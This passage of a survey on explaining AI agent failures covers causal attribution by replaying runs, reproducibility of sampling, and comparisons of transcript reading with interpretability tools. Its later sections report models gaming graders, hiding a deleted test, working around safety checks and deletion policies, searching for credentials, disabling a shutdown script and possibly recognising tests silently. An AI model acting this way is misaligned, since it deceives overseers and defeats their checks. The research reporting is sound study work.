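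Elsewhere, a step's position is a serious problem for evaluation, because guessing from position alone can score well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in its data. The paper recommends reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind. By that measure, the methods it tested gain nothing on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems keep a clear advantage on other data.

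They also asked how often a failed run has a decisive step. Using customer-service runs from τ-bench, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. It isn't clear which step to blame in such a run, so if a benchmark requires a single answer, that answer will depend on the benchmark's conventions. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) mentions a successor, *Who&When Pro*, with 12,000 failed runs. It should help with the small samples but may not resolve which step to blame.

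### A run that one can calculate by hand

It is hard to tell whether an attribution method is right when the true cause is uncertain. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, therefore works with a run of four steps whose causes are known exactly. Each action is either 0 or 1:

- a₀ is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- a₁ is a retrieval, also a coin flip.
- a₂ is another coin flip that affects nothing.
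- a₃ is a tool call. It copies a₁ with probability q and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is y = w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₃, where a₁ is the retrieval and a₃ is the tool call. The retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call, which copies the retrieval if u₃, a random number between 0 and 1, is below q. Mahale sets q = 0.9 and w = 0.5. In the recorded run, u₃ was 0.77, so the call copied the retrieval. The actions a₀ to a₃ were 0, 1, 1, 1, which makes y = 1.

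The total effect of a step is the average change in y after redrawing it and letting the rest of the run respond. There are two versions, depending on the randomness that the later steps use:

TE_fresh(k) = E[y | redraw a_k, new randomness afterwards] − y_recorded

TE_same(k) = E[y | redraw a_k, original randomness afterwards] − y_recorded

Shah's method measures TE_fresh. Redrawing a₀ with fresh randomness restarts the whole run. The retrieval and the tool call each average 0.5, so y averages 0.5 and the effect is −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same average and the same effect, so a step that affects nothing gets the same score as the step that mattered most. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal on every run of this chain.

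With the original randomness, redrawing a₀ leaves the retrieval's coin showing 1. The tool call copies that 1 as before, so y stays at 1 and the effect is exactly 0. If we redraw the retrieval instead, the tool call copies the new a₁ because u₃ = 0.77. Then y equals the new a₁, which averages ½, so the effect is −0.50.

Mahale splits this total into a direct and a mediated part. The direct effect is the change in y when we redraw a step but hold every later action at its recorded value:

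DE(k) = E[y | redraw a_k, later actions as recorded] − y_recorded

The mediated effect is the remainder, ME(k) = TE_same(k) − DE(k). It measures how much a step affected the outcome by changing what the agent did later. For the retrieval, holding the tool call at 1 gives y = 0.5·a₁ + 0.5, which averages 0.75. The direct effect is therefore −0.25, and the mediated effect is also −0.25.

| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, original randomness | Direct | Mediated |
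|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, affects nothing | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a₂, affects nothing | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Mahale argues that the choice of randomness determines whether one can tell an inert step from a decisive one. This is true of individual scores, but subtracting neighbouring scores in the fresh-randomness column, as in the refund example, separates the steps correctly without controlling any randomness. It gives contributions of 0 for a₀, 0.45 for the retrieval, 0 for a₂ and 0.05 for the tool call. The original randomness is needed for the narrower question of what would have happened in this particular run, with its actual random draws, which might well matter to someone contesting a single refused loan.

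Mahale also applied Shah's point-of-commitment rule to 60 random runs of the chain. The rule selected the tool call every time, but the retrieval had the largest effect under the original randomness in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale doesn't consider this a flaw in Shah's rule, because the rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the largest effect shows which choice made the difference. A developer who reports "the cause" should say which of these they measured.

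### When the decisive step scores zero

Under the original randomness, a step that affects nothing always scores zero. Unfortunately, a step that scores zero may still have mattered.

Suppose u₃ had been 0.95, which makes the tool call the opposite of the retrieval. The retrieval was 1, so the tool call was 0, and y was 0.5. If we redraw the retrieval and get 0, the same u₃ makes the tool call 1, and y is again 0.5. The retrieval's direct effect on this run is still −0.25, but its effect through the tool call cancels that, so its total effect is exactly zero. This cancellation happens on about one run in ten, and more reruns don't help because there is no noise to average away.

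The cancellation is exact only when w = ½. At w = 0.6, the total effect on such a run would be −0.10 and the direct effect −0.30, so the step would appear to have a small effect rather than none. In a real agent, partial cancellation seems more likely than exact cancellation.

The result also depends on how the randomness enters the chain, which Mahale doesn't discuss. In the chain, a high u₃ reverses whatever the retrieval returned. An ordinary sampler would set the tool call to 1 if u₃ falls below 0.9 when the retrieval is 1, and below 0.1 when it is 0. The probabilities are the same, so you couldn't distinguish the two versions by rerunning them, however many times. But with u₃ = 0.95, the ordinary sampler sets the tool call to 0 for either retrieval value, and redrawing the retrieval has an effect of −0.25 instead of zero. TE_same therefore partly measures how the sampling software is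 designed.

A step can also score zero because redrawing it never changes the action. If q = 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so every redraw returns the same action and every effect is zero, even though the call did write the result. Mahale calls this the absence of a measurement and recommends reporting how often redrawing changed the action. The buried instruction that works every time is an example, and it would be very misleading to summarize it as "redrawing the decision had no effect".

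Estimating the direct effect raises a separate problem, because holding the tool call at 1 when the redrawn retrieval is 0 forces a combination that would occur only 10% of the time. In the refund run, this would be an agent that decides against a refund but issues one anyway. Mahale therefore reports how plausible the held actions are, and treats the split between direct and mediated effects as uncertain when those actions are implausible.

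It's better to report a step's direct and mediated effects, with their signs, than the share of its influence that was mediated. That share is half for the retrieval in the chain, but it can exceed 100% when the two effects have opposite signs. The signs can differ when, for example, a retrieval supports approving a loan but also prompts a later check that raises an objection. Mahale gives an example with a total effect of +0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, which makes the mediated share 133%. Statisticians have known about this problem for decades.

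### Reusing the randomness of a language model

Keeping the original randomness is simple for a coin flip but much harder for a language model. To pick a token, the software can lay the probabilities of all tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and take the token it lands on. An intervention changes the history, which changes the probabilities. A change near the start of the line shifts the boundaries after it, so the same random number may land on a different token.

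Mahale calculated how often reusing the random number gives the same token. Total variation distance measures the difference between two distributions as the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one into the other. At a distance of 0.18, the token stayed the same 41% of the time in one test with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000 tokens.

A technique called maximal coupling keeps the original token as often as the two distributions allow, which is 82% of the time (1 − 0.18) for any vocabulary. It needs both the original and the new probabilities, so the developer has to store the original ones or recompute them.

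Even this doesn't preserve much text. If every token had an 82% chance of staying the same, only about 14% of continuations would match the original after ten tokens, and a 250-token call would almost never match. The agent might still reach the same decision in other words. But "what this agent would have done with the same luck" is much vaguer for a page of reasoning than for a coin flip. For most debugging, it is probably enough to rerun the agent many times with fresh randomness.

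### What a rerun needs

All of these methods have to put the agent back at step k and let it continue. This requires more than the tokens and weights needed to recompute its activations.

The model has to respond as it did before, or at least with the same probabilities. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can give different texts. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 distinct texts, which first diverged at the 103rd token.

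Small rounding differences cause this, not random sampling. They depend on how many requests the server handles together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token then follows from a different text. With software that computes each request the same way regardless of load, all 1,000 completions were identical. According to Mahale, this holds only for one type of GPU and one version of the software.

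Developers using a hosted model usually can't control any of this, but they can measure it by replaying the run unchanged and counting how often the actions differ. Mahale argues that nobody should report an effect smaller than this background level. Shah's tool reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones. Shah found that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

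The tools are often the harder part to rerun. The refund tool needs a harmless substitute, and the lookup tool needs one that can handle queries missing from the recorded run, because the agent may look up a different order this time. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that hidden state, irreversible operations and outside services that change over time all require saved snapshots that a text log can't replace. Mahale proposes that each tool be marked in advance as safe or unsafe to run again, and that the rerun block and record any call to an unsafe tool.

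So far, the evidence that these estimators work comes from much simpler settings. Shah checked them on artificial causal models with known answers and demonstrated the software with mocked tools, but excluded real side effects. Mahale checked the effects against hand calculations on artificial chains and the coupling results on artificial probability distributions, without running a language model. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the signals that monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took, match the steps' causal effects. The experiment needed a live system in a regulated industry, which wasn't available, so Mahale published the plan without results. These checks show that the formulas and code recover the causes built into small models, but not how accurate the methods are on a long run with real tools.

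### The records attribution would need

Mahale lists twelve requirements for records that would make this kind of attribution possible. They include the order of the steps, every input and output, the source of each random number and the probabilities it was applied to, the exact serving software and hardware, and the outside state each tool read. Developers can make the randomness reproducible with no added overhead if they plan for it, but they can't do so after a run.

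On Mahale's reading, EU law doesn't currently require such records. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has given people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. The Act's logging duties for these systems don't apply until December 2, 2027. Even then, the Act will set minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and providers may delete logs after six months unless other rules require them to keep the logs longer.

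## When is the transcript enough, and when must one look inside the model?

Looking inside an agent requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading agents. White-box methods therefore have to reveal something that reading the transcript or rerunning the agent would miss.

### The case for the transcript

An ordinary agent passes almost all of its state from call to call as text, so a complete transcript contains nearly everything each call had to work with. It also covers the parts of a run that happen outside the model and so have no activations. If the lookup tool returns another customer's order, the transcript shows the mistake, but the model's activations may show only that it read a normal-looking order.

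Much of the model's own computation also passes through text, because the model has to write out long chains of dependent steps in some form. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team considers monitoring written reasoning imperfect but surprisingly helpful, especially on the most complex tasks.

An agent with a hidden aim would have to keep it out of the transcript, and current models seem to be bad at that. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave several models a password and told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning. Another model then tried to extract it. No model kept the secret reliably over a long conversation. Hiding a motive that nobody asks about is probably easier, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

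An agent could also escape notice by misbehaving so rarely that it never does so in a test run. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts, Mythos Preview took the action 18 times when the prompt explained how to make a random choice, and twice when the prompt only contained a random string. It never took the action in the other three settings. These low rates make it less likely, for now, that a model could deliberately save its bad behaviour for deployment, where it takes far more actions than in testing.

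Sometimes researchers can explain an agent's behavior just by reading its transcript and changing its prompt. Google DeepMind's team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through mathematics problems in a terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it did this because it couldn't reconcile the shutdown with the instruction to finish the problems, rather than to preserve itself. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. This causal test didn't require examining any activations.

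### The case for looking inside

A model can make a simple decision without writing any reasoning. In the study of "write" and "discuss" prompts, one forward pass determined whether the model called a tool, and the transcript of such a call shows the action but not how the model chose it. Even written reasoning can omit something that affected the answer, as when the professor's hint changed a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

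A judge that reads only text can check whether different parts of the text agree. Anthropic's audits, for example, measure "unfaithful thinking", which is reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's output. The UK AI Security Institute found a discrepancy between reasoning and output 1.6% of the time for Opus 5 and 15.6% of the time for Mythos 5, as reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The institute could measure this because it had the full reasoning. But a model whose reasoning and output agree could still have acted for some other reason.

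Reasoning also has to be readable. The same audits found less unfaithful thinking in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8 but more illegible thinking, meaning text that is hard for a person to follow. Google DeepMind's team warns that changes to training could accidentally make written reasoning less useful for monitoring, for instance by putting pressure on its content. A developer who penalises suspicious thoughts may get a model that keeps the same aims but stops mentioning them.

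The UK institute's results also show that a model may be able to recognise a test without saying so. Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in 9.8% of the institute's unprompted evaluations, but when the researchers asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. Recognising a test when asked doesn't mean that the model was thinking about it during the run, but the institute concluded that it couldn't rule this out, so good behaviour in its tests might not carry over to deployment.

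Readers outside Anthropic have made the same complaint about its methods. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators come mostly from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### A comparison that leaves out the agent's model

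*From Features to Actions* appears to compare attribution methods directly with transcript analysis. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that attribution methods work for single predictions but can't reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run, while transcript analysis can.

The single-prediction experiment used two small classifiers trained to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, were used to find the words that influenced the result. Rank correlation measured how stable the ranking of words was after small changes to the input, with 1 meaning an identical order. It was 0.86 for logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network.

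The agent data consisted of 50 runs of o4-mini on TAU-bench Airline, where the agent handles customer-service requests through tools, and 33 runs of GPT-4.1 on AssistantBench, where it looks for information on the web. GPT-5 received each transcript without the run's score and flagged violations in six categories, including choosing the wrong tool and losing track of the state of the task.

On the airline tasks, losing track of the state was the best predictor of failure. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this flag and 73.5% of those without it. That is a drop of 36 percentage points, which the paper's abstract expresses as a 49% reduction in the probability of success. The percentages correspond to 6 successes in 16 runs and 25 in 34, so a rough 95% interval for the drop runs from 8 to 64 points. This was also the largest difference among six categories, which makes it more likely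 to be partly luck. (These counts add up to 31 successes, whereas the paper's summary of the same benchmark gives 28.)

AssistantBench provides much weaker evidence, because only two runs succeeded. The judge flagged a wrong choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in neither successful run. The paper describes such errors as decisive, but even if tool choice made no difference, there would be about a 27% chance that neither successful run would be flagged.

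A flagged error also doesn't necessarily cause the run to fail. On the airline tasks, the flag for incorrect tool use appeared more often in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag captures minor errors that the agent can recover from, or that agents making more complex tool calls trigger it more often. Rerunning the agent with the faulty call corrected would help to decide between these explanations.

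To combine the two approaches, they reduced each airline run to its six flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that regression. SHAP ranked misalignment with the user's intent first, followed closely by losing track of the state and incorrect tool use. They conclude that attribution can show which problems matter across runs but not where a particular run went wrong.

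This isn't a fair test of white-box methods, or even of attribution. SHAP explained a regression with six yes-or-no inputs, none of which recorded the step at which anything happened, so it couldn't have located a failure however well it worked. Nobody examined the activations of o4-mini or GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public, and the paper explicitly places mechanistic interpretability outside its scope. The numbers for the two settings also measure different things: one is the stability of a ranking and the other is a correlation with failure. The paper doesn't measure how often GPT-5 identified the right problem, which matters because judges still miss many faulty steps in Who&When.

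The study shows that someone can extract a plausible diagnosis from a transcript alone, but not what the activations would have added. A fair test of that would be to run an open-weight agent on tasks with known errors, give one group the transcripts and another the transcripts plus the activations, and count how many causes each group found.

### What Anthropic found in agents' activations

Anthropic's use of the tools on its own agents provides better evidence on that question. Anthropic tried attribution graphs, SAE features and tools that turn activations into text while evaluating Claude Opus 4.6, then used some of these methods more widely on Mythos Preview and Opus 5.

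The least familiar is the activation verbalizer, a language model that receives the activation vector at one token and writes a short description of what the vector represents. For Opus 5, the verbalizer is part of a natural language autoencoder. A second model tries to rebuild the original vector from the description alone, and training rewards both models when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. A description that helps with rebuilding should contain real information about the vector. But training doesn't directly reward true statements, and Anthropic warns that a verbalizer may invent details. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if the descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens.

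Anthropic first used SAE features to search transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. It chose features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, recorded the highest activation in each transcript, and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the results and removed the uninteresting ones, such as transcripts where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

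In one flagged run, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, it got around the limits of its tools in a web browser. Both problems were visible in the commands, so the features were useful mainly for finding these transcripts among many others. Google DeepMind's team had language models read the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro and also found unusual behaviour. We can't tell which method finds more without running both on the same transcripts.

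The transcript of a third run looked more innocent. The model was asked to delete some files but had mistakenly been given no deletion tool, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered doing this, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a run might teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as wrong. The transcript alone would have given little reason for this concern.

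The next table covers more detailed investigations. The first four are from early versions of Mythos Preview and the last three are from early versions of Opus 5.

| Episode | What the text showed | What the activations added |
|---|---|---|
| A safety check blocks a setting | The model agrees with the block, then leaves a place for the user to add the setting | Features for evasion and secrecy, but descriptions of the workaround as legitimate |
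| A forbidden answer appears in search results | The model uses it and plans a margin of error that won't look suspicious | No worrying features during the search, then features for cheating once the answer appeared |
| A task forbids macros | The model uses them and adds an unused variable stating that it didn't | Descriptions of the variable as a trick to mislead a grader |
| A fix breaks an old test | The model deletes the test file and doesn't mention this in its report | Descriptions of worry about how a grader would treat the deletion |
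| An expense falls under two rules | The model plans to count it twice and note the overlap, then omits the note | Descriptions saying that a grader probably won't care |
| A policy blocks a deletion | The model chooses a workaround without asking the user | Descriptions saying that the user had already approved |
| The model leaves notes for later sessions | Ordinary notes about the task | Descriptions of the notes as self-preservation |

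In most of these episodes, a careful reader would have found the bad action without any white-box tool. The unused variable is plainly false, and the expense report contradicts the plan in the reasoning. In the forbidden-answer episode, the model wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which leaves very little ambiguity about whether it knew that its actions were deceptive. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, however, says in its summary that the outputs and reasoning left this ambiguous.

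The activations mostly add a possible reason for the action. In an example from Google DeepMind's team, an agent introduces a security flaw into important code, and the developer needs to respond very differently if the agent was scheming than if it was confused. The blocked deletion could be a case of confusion, because the descriptions suggest that the model mistakenly believed it had permission.

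The descriptions may also mention approval because commands that delete data usually follow it, so a verbalizer that detects an imminent deletion might add it by association. Anthropic could test this by inserting an explicit refusal from the user just before the action. If the descriptions still mentioned approval, they would probably reflect the kind of command more than the model's belief about whether this user approved.

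The evidence that the search for the answer was accidental has a similar weakness. It rests partly on inactive features, and an SAE can't activate a feature it never learned. In the episode with the deleted test, the verbalizer mentioned a grader at about a tenth of the tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for one. Anthropic attributes this to limits of its SAE, which may have been too small. If so, the inactive features in the search episode are weak evidence too.

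In the blocked-setting case, results from the two tools seem to conflict about whether the model was doing anything wrong. Anthropic suggests that the features tracked getting around a check, and that the model considered this acceptable. That explanation fits both results. Someone using only one tool could easily draw the wrong conclusion, since a list of active features named "evasion" and "secrecy" sounds like proof of bad intent.

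The grader descriptions also need a control, because the model may represent a grader even when it is working honestly. Nearly every training task has a grader, and the prompt in the deleted-test episode mentioned a reward. Showing that the thought about a grader led to the deletion would require removing that thought and checking whether the deletion became less likely. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about graders affected what Mythos Preview did.

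These episodes were also selected cases. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran a Claude-based investigator on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, and told it to look for differences between the text and the activations. The resulting themes can't show how often such differences occur, or how many of the investigator's readings were wrong. For earlier versions of Mythos Preview, clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts.

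### Beliefs that never reach the text

Anthropic has more systematic evidence on whether a model represents its situation as a test. It took conversations from its automated audits of Mythos Preview and removed those whose scenarios mentioned testing or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer at the point just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write.

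In 83.0% of the replies, neither the text nor the descriptions contained any sign that the model suspected a test. Another 9.4% were unclear, and the remaining 7.6% contained such a sign, though in most of those the model didn't mention its suspicion. For comparison, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 replies from real Claude Code sessions and found signs of suspicion in seven, or 0.3%.

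This comparison makes it unlikely that the verbalizer reports test awareness indiscriminately. It isn't conclusive, because the audits involve dramatic situations and most coding sessions don't. Anthropic acknowledges that high-stakes deployments might also produce more false readings. Results from a separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's, though some conversations triggered both.

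Anthropic then used steering as a causal test. It built three directions from pairs of prompts, such as one in which an agent recognises a test and one in which it doesn't. Subtracting these directions from the activations of an earlier version of Mythos Preview modestly increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Random directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

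Reading transcripts could not have produced this result. Researchers can delete a sentence in which the model says it suspects a test, but only if the model writes one. The alternative is to make the test more realistic, as the UK institute tried to do. This requires no access to activations, but researchers must notice what gave the test away. Ideally they would do both, since the two approaches are likely to fail for different reasons.

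### Steering an agent before it acts

Anthropic also investigated destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked the model to delete. It cut off real Claude Code sessions just before such an action, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them many times, and steered the model with different directions.

Steering with directions for calm, positive emotions made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering with directions for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the same positive directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. Anthropic suggests that negative emotion makes the model stop and think, so it is more likely to consider the risks.

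A transcript reader would have found part of this explanation. They could see in the text whether the model stopped to reason, and resampling could show that reasoning makes destructive actions less likely. The link with positive emotion is new information, and few people would have guessed it, because an angry agent seems more likely to delete things than a relaxed one.

Another experiment shows that a feature's name is a poor guide to its effect. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Turning the feature down stopped the search, because the model worked on the task by ordinary means and never considered searching. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model recognised the request as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common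 and a larger one led to refusals.

Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the dangerous action and disapproval of it. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, but the similarity is weak (0.13 for the top three, where 1 means the same direction). Whether or not this interpretation is right, a monitor can't use the feature's activation alone to distinguish an agent that is about to do something dangerous from one that is about to decline.

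### Starting with the simplest method

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on which it can measure progress, and uses model internals where standard techniques fail. It no longer aims for a nearly complete understanding of a network. The team considers interpretability good at suggesting what might be driving a behaviour but weak at giving complete or precise explanations.

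Anthropic's experience supports this order of work. It investigated why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during Mythos Preview's later training. Changes in individual features explained little, partly because a feature's effect could change during training. In some cases, searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour turned up examples that had rewarded it.

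The refund agent's developer should start with the transcript. The developer can find the buried instruction there and test its effect without examining activations, and can limit refunds without knowing how the model represents a customer's authority.

The developer would have better reason to look inside the model if the agent granted improper refunds to real customers but never in tests, and its reasoning never mentioned testing. The developer would also have better reason to look if the agent ignored a clear refusal from the approval system, because the remedy depends on whether it misread the refusal or understood it and went ahead. In both cases, the activations can suggest an explanation that isn't in the text. The developer would still have to test that explanation by steering the model or by changing the situation and running the agent again.

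For live monitoring, probing activations can be preferable to reading the transcript, even if the text contains the same information, because probes take little compute. Google DeepMind's team proposes using probes as a first layer and reserving more resource-intensive investigations for the behaviour the probes flag.

None of this shows how to explain a long piece of reasoning from the model's internals. In theory, researchers could reduce the reasoning to a few important forward passes and study those. The team thinks that choosing these passes without losing important information is an open but tractable problem.

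Transcripts could also become less informative if models stop reasoning in words. Some experimental models pass vectors instead of tokens from one reasoning step to the next, and a vector can hold much more information than a token. Google DeepMind's team thinks the field is likely to move this way eventually. A transcript of such an agent would still list its tool calls and their results, but not the reasoning between them. To read that reasoning, researchers would need a way to translate the vectors into text.

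## How can an explanation of a run be tested?

It is easy to come up with plausible explanations of what an agent did, but harder to find out which one is right. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named that cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

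For a single forward pass, a researcher can swap the landmark in the prompt and check whether the network's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". For an agent's run, usually nobody knows the true cause, so an explanation can't be checked against it. A run also seldom repeats, so an explanation can predict only how often something will happen. If an agent fails half the time, the failure rates of two batches of 30 runs will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 15% of the time, even when nothing has changed between them. Telling a 50% failure rate from a 60% one takes about 400 runs of each version.

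Several explanations can also be true at once because they answer different questions. The refund agent paid because of the buried instruction, because it chose a refund in its second call, because attention heads copied the word "refund", and because the refund tool had no approval step. Testing an explanation requires first specifying which event it explains, what could have happened instead, and whether the proposed cause is in the network, the text or the tools.

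A good explanation of a run makes predictions that could be wrong. It is faithful if those predictions hold when someone changes the run, and complete if the causes it names account for most of the difference between the failure and the alternative. It should leave out whatever made no difference, and another competent analyst should reach the same explanation.

A readable explanation can still be unfaithful, so readability isn't a sufficient test. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns each explanation into five predictions about how a model would act in edited situations, then checks them. On questions about plans, explanations from an ordinary language model scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.17 for faithfulness. The benchmark scores informativeness separately because an explanation that claims very little is less likely to be wrong.

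### Planting the cause

Researchers can test an explanation against a known cause by building that cause into the system. Shah and Mahale did this when they checked their replay methods on artificial chains. Researchers can also train a network to contain a known mechanism. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for single-pass methods, includes a network trained to solve the puzzle about Mary and John with a known circuit. The benchmark measures how well each method ranks the circuit's connections above the others.

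Exact activation patching measures the effect of each connection directly. On the planted circuit, it had an AUC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. On ordinary GPT-2, it did better than every other method, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. AUC and error measure different things, and exact patching also did poorly on one other ordinary model, perhaps because its long running time limited it to fewer examples. Still, someone who chose a method by its AUC on the planted circuit would have rejected the best method for GPT-2.

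Planted behaviours can also be too easy to find. In an auditing game, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not reveal, and test whether a tool helps an investigator discover it. Tools that read activations have done well at this. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an investigator can often succeed by looking for concepts that are active in the network but absent from the prompt. When an ordinary model does something odd, the cause is usually some detail of the prompt, so there is no such concept to find.

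For agents, it seems better to plant the cause in the environment rather than in the model, such as an instruction buried in a customer's message or an outdated note in a memory file. The model then processes it with its ordinary mechanisms. But a single conspicuous cue is still easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method for more faithful reasoning that gained 35 percentage points on prompts with a planted hint, but 2 points on more general questions.

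### Predicting what a change would do

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different. It needs no answer key for the explanation itself, because the researcher can run the changed input and see. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure in two phases. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the changed input, e the explanation and P the predictor, who may be a person or another model:

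- without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation is useful to the extent that ŷ₂ matches the model's real answer to x′ more often than ŷ₁ does. The first phase matters because a good predictor may get the answer right without the explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built a pipeline called CHIVE that produces such tests from behaviour nobody planted. For the main evaluation, it started with 4,714 prompts and worked as follows:

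1. The target model, such as Gemma 3 27B, answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes/no question for detecting the behaviour, which then stays fixed.
3. An Opus agent proposes causes and tests them in roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and a separate model applies the yes/no question to them.
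4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The pipeline averages five such scores and keeps investigations that reach 8.

In one case, Gemma looked at a function called randomNum(max, min) and wrongly reported that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, so the original names had caused the error.

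Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results of the edits, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigating agent thought each was worth testing. After removing vague, unrepeatable and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

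They then tested whether interpretability tools helped a predictor judge these claims. Every predictor saw the transcript, and some could also query an SAE, a natural language autoencoder like the one Anthropic used on Opus 5, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUC for the claims about Gemma.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
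|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, with more queries, or with a model that reasoned before answering.

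The tool outputs usually mentioned both the relevant prompt detail and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit mattered, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for three. Opus also tended to predict no effect more often when given these descriptions, which lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

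Few of the cases involve agents. Real conversations with chatbots make up 91.3% of the prompts, and the other 8.7% have system prompts or tools. One tool-using case shows how a description can mislead. A user asks what goals streamers on Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma requests the goals of the channel "xqc". The name appears in the prompt only as a default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's description mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the name to Gemma's training and predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. But when the default was changed, Gemma no longer requested xqc's goals. The predictor had got this right without the autoencoder.

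Even in these cases, CHIVE explains only the model's next response. Karvonen and colleagues used longer scenarios with simulated tool results, but they split each scenario into separate prompts, one for each reply, and used these prompts only to test models trained to predict their own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline to produce training data, again with single responses to chat prompts. Nobody has yet applied CHIVE to an explanation that links a cause in the first step of a run to a failure in the tenth.

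### What the CHIVE result means for agents

The test favours a reader of transcripts, because every true cause is something that a prompt edit can change. Samuel Marks, a co-author of the paper, makes this point in a comment on the post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He thought the tools could plausibly have helped, so their failure lowered his opinion of them. But he expects them to be most useful where behavioural tests are hard to build, for example when a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

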